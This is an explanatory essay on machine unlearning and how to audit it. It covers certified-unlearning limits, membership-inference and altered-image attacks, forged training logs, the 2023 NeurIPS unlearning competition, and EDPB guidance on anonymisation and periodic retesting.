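Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, point out that the proof for noisy fine-tuning covers any two starting points, including a network with random weights. If the procedure reliably produced a good model from the original one, it would have to do so almost as reliably from random weights, which would make it an equally fast way to train from scratch. Unlearning with this kind of guarantee therefore cannot be both accurate and much faster than the best available way to retrain.

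Koloskova and colleagues suggest that the savings in the table arise because the model keeps useful information from its original training. In the run they plot, however, each noisy step halves the existing weights, so less than a billionth of the original weights is left after 30 steps. The savings may instead arise because the noisy phase is a good way to start training on the retain set.

Model size is another obstacle because every weight receives noise, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Going from 20,000 weights to 5 million makes it about 16 times as long. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image model, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88 per cent to below 20 per cent and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

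Their version adds noise to one block of weights at a time. It also replaces the worst-case distance between the original model and a retrained one with an estimate of the actual distance. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, this greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. But the guarantee holds only if the estimate is right, and measuring the distance directly would require a retrained model. Dolgova and Stich say that certified unlearning still scales poorly to very large models and to small values of ε.

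### Altered images and residual knowledge

A guarantee covers only the property in its definition. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, looked at how models respond to slightly altered copies of forgotten images. They add faint random noise to an image 100 times and compare how often two models still give the correct label:

$$r = \frac{\text{share correct for the unlearned model}}{\text{share correct for the retrained model}}$$

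They treat a value above 1 as a sign of residual knowledge. In each experiment, the models had to forget half of the images in one class.

One experiment used a reduced version of CIFAR-10 with five classes and the NTK method, which treats the network as approximately linear and calculates the update in a single step. The unlearned model correctly labelled 93 per cent of the unaltered forgotten images, and the retrained model 87 per cent. With the strongest noise, the figures were 79 and 69 per cent, so the noise widened the gap from 6 points to 10. The ratio was above 1 for 48 of the 100 forgotten images.

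They tested a form of noisy fine-tuning on the full CIFAR-10. At a lower noise level, the ratio was above 1 for 8.5 per cent of forgotten images. Overall, though, the unlearned model classified only 50 per cent of the altered images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the retrained model. For most images, the unlearned model did worse than a retrained one.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that altered images can distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones even when the unlearning is certified. They accept that the limit on attacks also covers any search for altered images. Their conclusion is compatible with that limit because their measure compares a single unlearned model with a single retrained model. Two models retrained with different random seeds would also disagree about some altered images, although neither trained on the originals. Someone with both models could find such an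 image, but the disagreement would not reveal whether either model had trained on the original.

The average ratio can mislead for the same reason. Suppose one retrained model recognises 80 per cent of the altered copies of one image and 40 per cent of the copies of another, while a second retrained model does the reverse. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, even though both models recognise 60 per cent of the copies on average. Hsu and colleagues do not report a comparison between two retrained models, which would show how much of their result comes from this effect.

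The study also includes an attempted proof that disagreement is inevitable. An (ε, δ) guarantee allows some models to be much more likely under one procedure than the other. The argument first shows that the chance of drawing such a model is at most $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, or about 3 in 100,000 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. It then treats this maximum as the actual probability, so the conclusion does not follow. The experiments do not resolve the question either, because the study gives no ε for the methods it describes as certified, and the assumptions behind those methods' proofs may not hold for the networks it tested.

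The study does show that tests on the original images alone can miss differences between models. Its remedy, which trains the model to mislabel altered copies of forgotten images, came closest to retraining on the usual measures. But with the strongest noise on CIFAR-10, the remedy overcorrected, and the model classified only 38 per cent of altered images correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the retrained model.

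### Why weights cannot prove deletion

Suppose a company announces that it has deleted Ann's record with a certified method. The proof covers the method, but an outsider sees only the resulting weights. Thudi and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the outsider cannot tell from the weights whether the company is telling the truth, because training with or without a given example can produce the same weights.

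Each training step moves the weights according to the average gradient of a small batch of examples. In a model with one weight, a batch with gradients of 1 and 5 has the same effect as a batch with gradients of 2 and 4, because both average 3. If Ann's record supplied the 5, the company could write a training log that lists the second batch instead, which would lead to exactly the same model without mentioning Ann. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a real network, the company would have to search for batches whose average gradients match closely enough.

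A dishonest company could therefore claim to have unlearned Ann's record without changing the model at all. Thudi and colleagues conclude that researchers need to redefine unlearning, for example by restricting the training process so that forgeries are harder to find. Definitions based on distributions partly avoid the problem, since they describe what a procedure would produce over many runs rather than a single set of weights. But an auditor then has to check the procedure itself: which data went in, which code ran and whether the random choices were really random. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest developer, and their evidence for deletion is a training algorithm that works if the developer implements it correctly.

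Schemes for checking deletion from outside can also fail. In a separate 2024 study, Binchi Zhang and colleagues sorted such schemes into two types and found a way to cheat each, so a company could pass the check while keeping information about the data it claimed to have removed.

### Attacks as a check on the code

Even if the developer is honest, a correct proof does not guarantee correct software. A programmer might set the noise too low, limit the gradients in the wrong place or leave a deleted record in one of SISA's slices. An attack can reveal such errors. If a method has a certified ε of 1 and a δ of 0.00001, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent should identify at most 2.7 per cent of forgotten examples. If it identifies 8 per cent, and the test is large enough to rule out chance, the certificate is wrong. Either the code contains an error or an assumption is false,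 such as the distance estimate used by Dolgova and Stich.

The tester has to use the same reference as the proof. For noisy fine-tuning, the models that never trained on the forgotten examples must go through the noisy steps too. Otherwise the attack may detect only the effects of the noise.

Attacks are also useful when a certificate is valid but loose. An ε of 50 puts almost no limit on how much a model can leak, so an attack may be the only practical way to estimate how much it does leak. But a failed attack is weak evidence that the code is correct. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues measured almost no leak even under a very loose certified limit, so it could easily miss a programming error that raised the true ε from 1 to 100.

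## Testing again as attacks improve

Without a proof, the evidence that unlearning worked can weaken even if the model stays the same. SCRUB, published in 2023, looked much more private under the population attacks used at the time than under U-LiRA a year later. A developer who relies on failed attacks as evidence should therefore state the conditions of each test and repeat the test when those conditions change.

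### What a test record should contain

A statement such as "the model resists relearning" is hard to check or update. A relearning attack that fails after 500 training steps may succeed after 5,000. A useful record would give:

- the date and the exact version of the model, including any rounding of its weights;
- the claim, and whether it concerns particular examples or a whole subject, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining and unlearning;
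- the threat model, especially what the attacker can see;
- the attacks, their settings and the examples they targeted;
- the compute budget, such as the number of shadow models, queries or training steps;
- the results, with those of the same attacks on a retrained model where one exists.

Repeated testing can conflict with deletion. To check whether a model still leaks Ann's scan, a tester needs the scan, which the hospital should have erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conflict for output filters, which may have to store the information they block. A hospital could instead recruit volunteers who let it keep their scans, train the model on a random half of those scans and later unlearn that half. But the volunteers may not include the patients with the most unusual scans, who are most at risk.

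### When to test again

Several events can make an old result unreliable:

- Someone publishes a stronger attack. If it needs only a model's outputs, a developer who kept the shadow models from the last test can run it cheaply.
- The developer releases a quantised or fine-tuned version. Rounding and further training have both brought back information that seemed to be gone.
- More people ask for deletion. Each request gives the method a new forget set, errors from repeated unlearning may add up, and removing some records can expose others.
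- The weights become public, through a release or a theft. Attackers can then train the model further and examine its activations.

When a new attack appears, the developer only has to run that attack, but a changed model needs the whole set of tests. Developers may overlook a new attack, so it also makes sense to test at regular intervals.

### Hosted models and published weights

If a new attack works on a hosted model, the developer can withdraw it, unlearn the data again or retrain from scratch. In the meantime, the developer can limit queries, hide confidence scores or filter outputs. These measures cannot recover answers people have already saved, but they make further leaks less likely.

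Nobody can recall copies of published weights, so any attack discovered later can be used on them. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a model cannot enforce output filters, because whoever runs it has to add them. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance each year that someone finds an attack that exposes the deleted data. A hosted model that the developer replaces after one year faces a 15 per cent risk, while a published model faces a 56 per cent risk over five years and 80 per cent over ten.

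Surviving current attacks is therefore a weaker reason to publish a model than to host one. Before publication, a developer can still retrain without the deleted data or use a certified method with a small ε. After publication, further tests can only help the developer warn people that they are exposed and avoid the same mistake in the next model.

Publishing a model's weights makes independent testing easier. Outside researchers found the weaknesses in the Harry Potter model and in RMU by studying published weights. A company that only hosts its model can limit who tests it and how.

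### An invented test record

In this invented example, a hospital hosts a model that classifies chest scans, and 4,000 volunteers have agreed to let the hospital keep their scans for testing. The hospital trained the model on a random 2,000 of these scans and later applied an approximate unlearning method to them.

| | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the test | Release of the unlearned model | Publication of a stronger attack |
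| Attacker's resources | Queries with confidence scores | The same, plus similar scans for training |
| Attack | One loss threshold for all scans | A separate rule for each scan |
| Compute | 1 GPU-hour | 256 shadow models, 300 GPU-hours |
| Unlearned scans flagged | 24 of 2,000 (1.2%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
| Unseen scans flagged | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| ε is at least (δ = 0) | 0 | 1.9 |

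The bounds on ε use the unfavourable ends of 95 per cent confidence intervals and treat the scans as independent. In October the hospital also ran the new attack on a model retrained without any of the volunteers' scans. The attack flagged about 1 per cent of each group, so the two groups did not differ in some way unrelated to training.

In May 2025 the hospital claimed that nobody could tell whether a deleted scan had been in the training data. It now says that an attacker with query access, similar scans and 300 GPU-hours can identify about 12 per cent of unlearned scans while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unseen ones. It also replaces the model with the retrained one.

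The May test never justified the original claim. If the hospital had said only that an attack with a single threshold found no measurable leak, that statement would still be true.

### The 2023 unlearning competition

Records from developers who use different tests are hard to compare. The main attempt at a common measurement was a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It ran on the contest website Kaggle from September to November 2023, and 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions.

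The original model sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups and classified about 96 per cent of test photographs correctly. The forget set contained about 2 per cent of the training photographs. The organisers never split one person's photographs between the forget set and the retain set, so the task resembled a group of users asking for their data to be deleted. Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models.

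The organisers, Triantafillou and colleagues, scored each submission as follows:

1. Run the submitted method 512 times on the original model, with different random choices, and train 512 models without the forget set.
2. For each forgotten photograph, find the largest ε that any of many decision rules gives.
3. Convert each ε into points. The lowest band, up to 0.5, earns one point, and the points halve with each further band of 0.5.
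4. Average the points over all the forgotten photographs to get the forgetting score $F$.
5. Reduce the score if the unlearned models are less accurate than the retrained ones:

$$\text{final score} = F \times \frac{\text{unlearned accuracy on retain set}}{\text{retrained accuracy on retain set}} \times \frac{\text{unlearned accuracy on test set}}{\text{retrained accuracy on test set}}$$

Speed did not affect the score, but a method had to finish all 512 runs within eight hours, or just under a minute per run. This was roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

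If three forgotten photographs have an ε of 0.3, 0.8 and 3.2, they score 1, 0.5 and about 0.016 points, so $F$ is about 0.51. A method that gave all three an ε of 0.8 would get almost the same score, 0.5, although none of its photographs would be as exposed as the third one. The organisers considered using the largest ε instead of an average, but many methods were about equally bad in the worst case, so the largest ε would hardly have distinguished them. When they later analysed 12 methods, some photographs had an ε close to 6, about the highest value the test could measure, under every method.

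In that analysis, several of the leading submissions scored higher than established methods such as SCRUB. The submission with the best forgetting score had reset 99 per cent of the weights in the network's main layers, and it also lost the most points for reduced accuracy. The organisers saw progress but warned that the teams had developed their methods by repeatedly trying to improve this score. When the organisers tried the submissions on handwritten characters, with little or no adjustment, only some still beat the established methods. In a small search, they found no settings that worked well for the winning submission.

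The table compares how many models a tester has to train for the full test and for the organisers' reduced versions, assuming 20 estimates of the forgetting score. Each estimate uses 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models.

| Approach | Original models | Retrained models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 | Standard for comparison |
| Repeated random draws from a pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | Similar scores |
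| The same models for every estimate | 1,024 | 1,024 | Similar scores, same ranking |
| A single original model | 1 | 1,024 | Score too low for the winning method |

The winning method adds no random noise, so when every run starts from the same original model, the results probably vary too little to match the range of retrained models. The competition had used this approach, which takes the least compute, with 512 models of each kind and only one estimate per submission. The approach that takes the second-least compute needs about a twentieth as much training as the standard one and seems a much better compromise.

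### What data-protection rules say about testing

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify them. Anyone assessing this has to consider "the available technology at the time of the processing and technological developments". An assessment from 2023 may therefore be out of date in 2026.

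The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities, applied this rule to AI models in December 2024. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract those data from the model, and also very unlikely that queries could reveal them, even by accident. This must be true for every person whose data the developer used, which an average like the competition's forgetting score cannot show.

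The EDPB also tells authorities to consider how often and how thoroughly a developer has tested a model. It warns that passing tests against known attacks, such as membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data, "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Ideally, the developer's documents should describe the threat model and say who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. Authorities may expect more testing for a publicly available model than for one that only employees can use.

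This advice concerns whether a model is anonymous, which authorities decide case by case. Successful unlearning does not make a model anonymous, because a developer who has removed Ann's record perfectly may still have a model that leaks Ben's. The EDPB also does not set a timetable for repeating tests.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) warn that re-identification usually becomes more likely as techniques improve and more information becomes available. If the risk is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again and the organisation is accountable for what it does with them. The draft recommends periodic reassessment as good practice and says that a security incident may also require one. Under the draft, assessors must consider only technological developments that are "reasonably foreseeable". According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft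 Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the public consultation ran until 30 October.

The draft also includes a test that resembles the retraining standard. Suppose someone can infer a fact about John Smith from an anonymised dataset. The assessor removes his records from the original data, repeats the anonymisation and checks whether the inference still works. If it works equally well, the inference does not depend on his data. Similarly, when an attack on an unlearned model produces a supposedly forgotten answer, trying the same attack on a retrained model helps show whether the answer depends on the forgotten data.

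The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from the same day, cover training data that developers collect from websites. Privacy World's legal commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) says the EDPB admits that developers cannot yet easily make a model unlearn something, but argues that some of the requirements do not take this into account. REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* explains that the safeguards for sensitive data collected by accident include resistance to extraction and continuous monitoring of outputs after release.

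### Whether unlearning can do what policymakers expect

Better testing would not solve every problem with unlearning as a policy tool. Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers often expect one technique both to remove data from a model and to control what the model produces. Removing data does not guarantee control over the output. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's holiday photographs from Disney parks.

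Controlling a model's outputs does not remove the data either, and whether that matters depends on the law. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to hide certain links from people searching in Europe, but it did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. A law that requires removal from the training data would be harder to satisfy with an output filter.

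A developer must also decide what belongs in the forget set. If a woman asks a company to remove her pictures from an image generator, her request may or may not cover family photographs, or street scenes where she appears in the background. An attack can test whether the chosen pictures still influence the model, but not whether the company chose the right ones.

Bogen and colleagues expect no major technical improvement soon. They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, rather than demand perfect results. Their argument is strongest against promises that a model can no longer produce something. It applies less when a person objects that a company used their record without consent, because Bogen and colleagues accept that retraining without the record may then be enough. What counts as reasonable changes over time. A population attack may have been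 an acceptable test in 2020, but a developer who relied on it alone in 2026 would be ignoring several years of published results.

### Objections to repeated testing

Companies may complain that repeated testing leaves them with no legal certainty, because a new attack could undermine a model's compliance overnight. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB does not expect organisations to reassess data that they found to be anonymous under its predecessor's 2014 criteria, although it still recommends periodic checks. Regulators could give companies similar relief by accepting an unlearning test until a fixed date or until one of the triggering events occurs.

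Such a rule would protect the company but not the people whose data the model leaks. Regulators could judge the company's past conduct by the attacks known at the time, while still requiring it to fix the model once a new attack works. A fix would come too late for published weights, which is a reason to require stronger evidence before publication.

The compute required is a more serious obstacle. Even the approach that needs the second-least compute in the competition's analysis requires about 2,000 trained models, which is infeasible for a large language model. A developer can test the method on smaller models, but the results may not carry over. A developer who cannot run a thorough test should make a narrower claim or use a method with a guarantee.

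Developers can also tune their methods to a public set of attacks. Shared software such as OpenUnlearning makes known attacks easy for both developers and testers to repeat. The competition's organisers kept their attacks secret and drew a new forget set for the final ranking, so teams could not win merely by fitting their methods to particular photographs. Teams could still use the public leaderboard to see which changes raised their scores.

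Outsiders cannot check the results of secret attacks. A testing body could keep new attacks secret for one round and then publish them, so that developers would always face some unfamiliar attacks and other researchers could later reproduce the results. It would also need people to study each method and design attacks tailored to it, because a fixed set of tests cannot replace this work.
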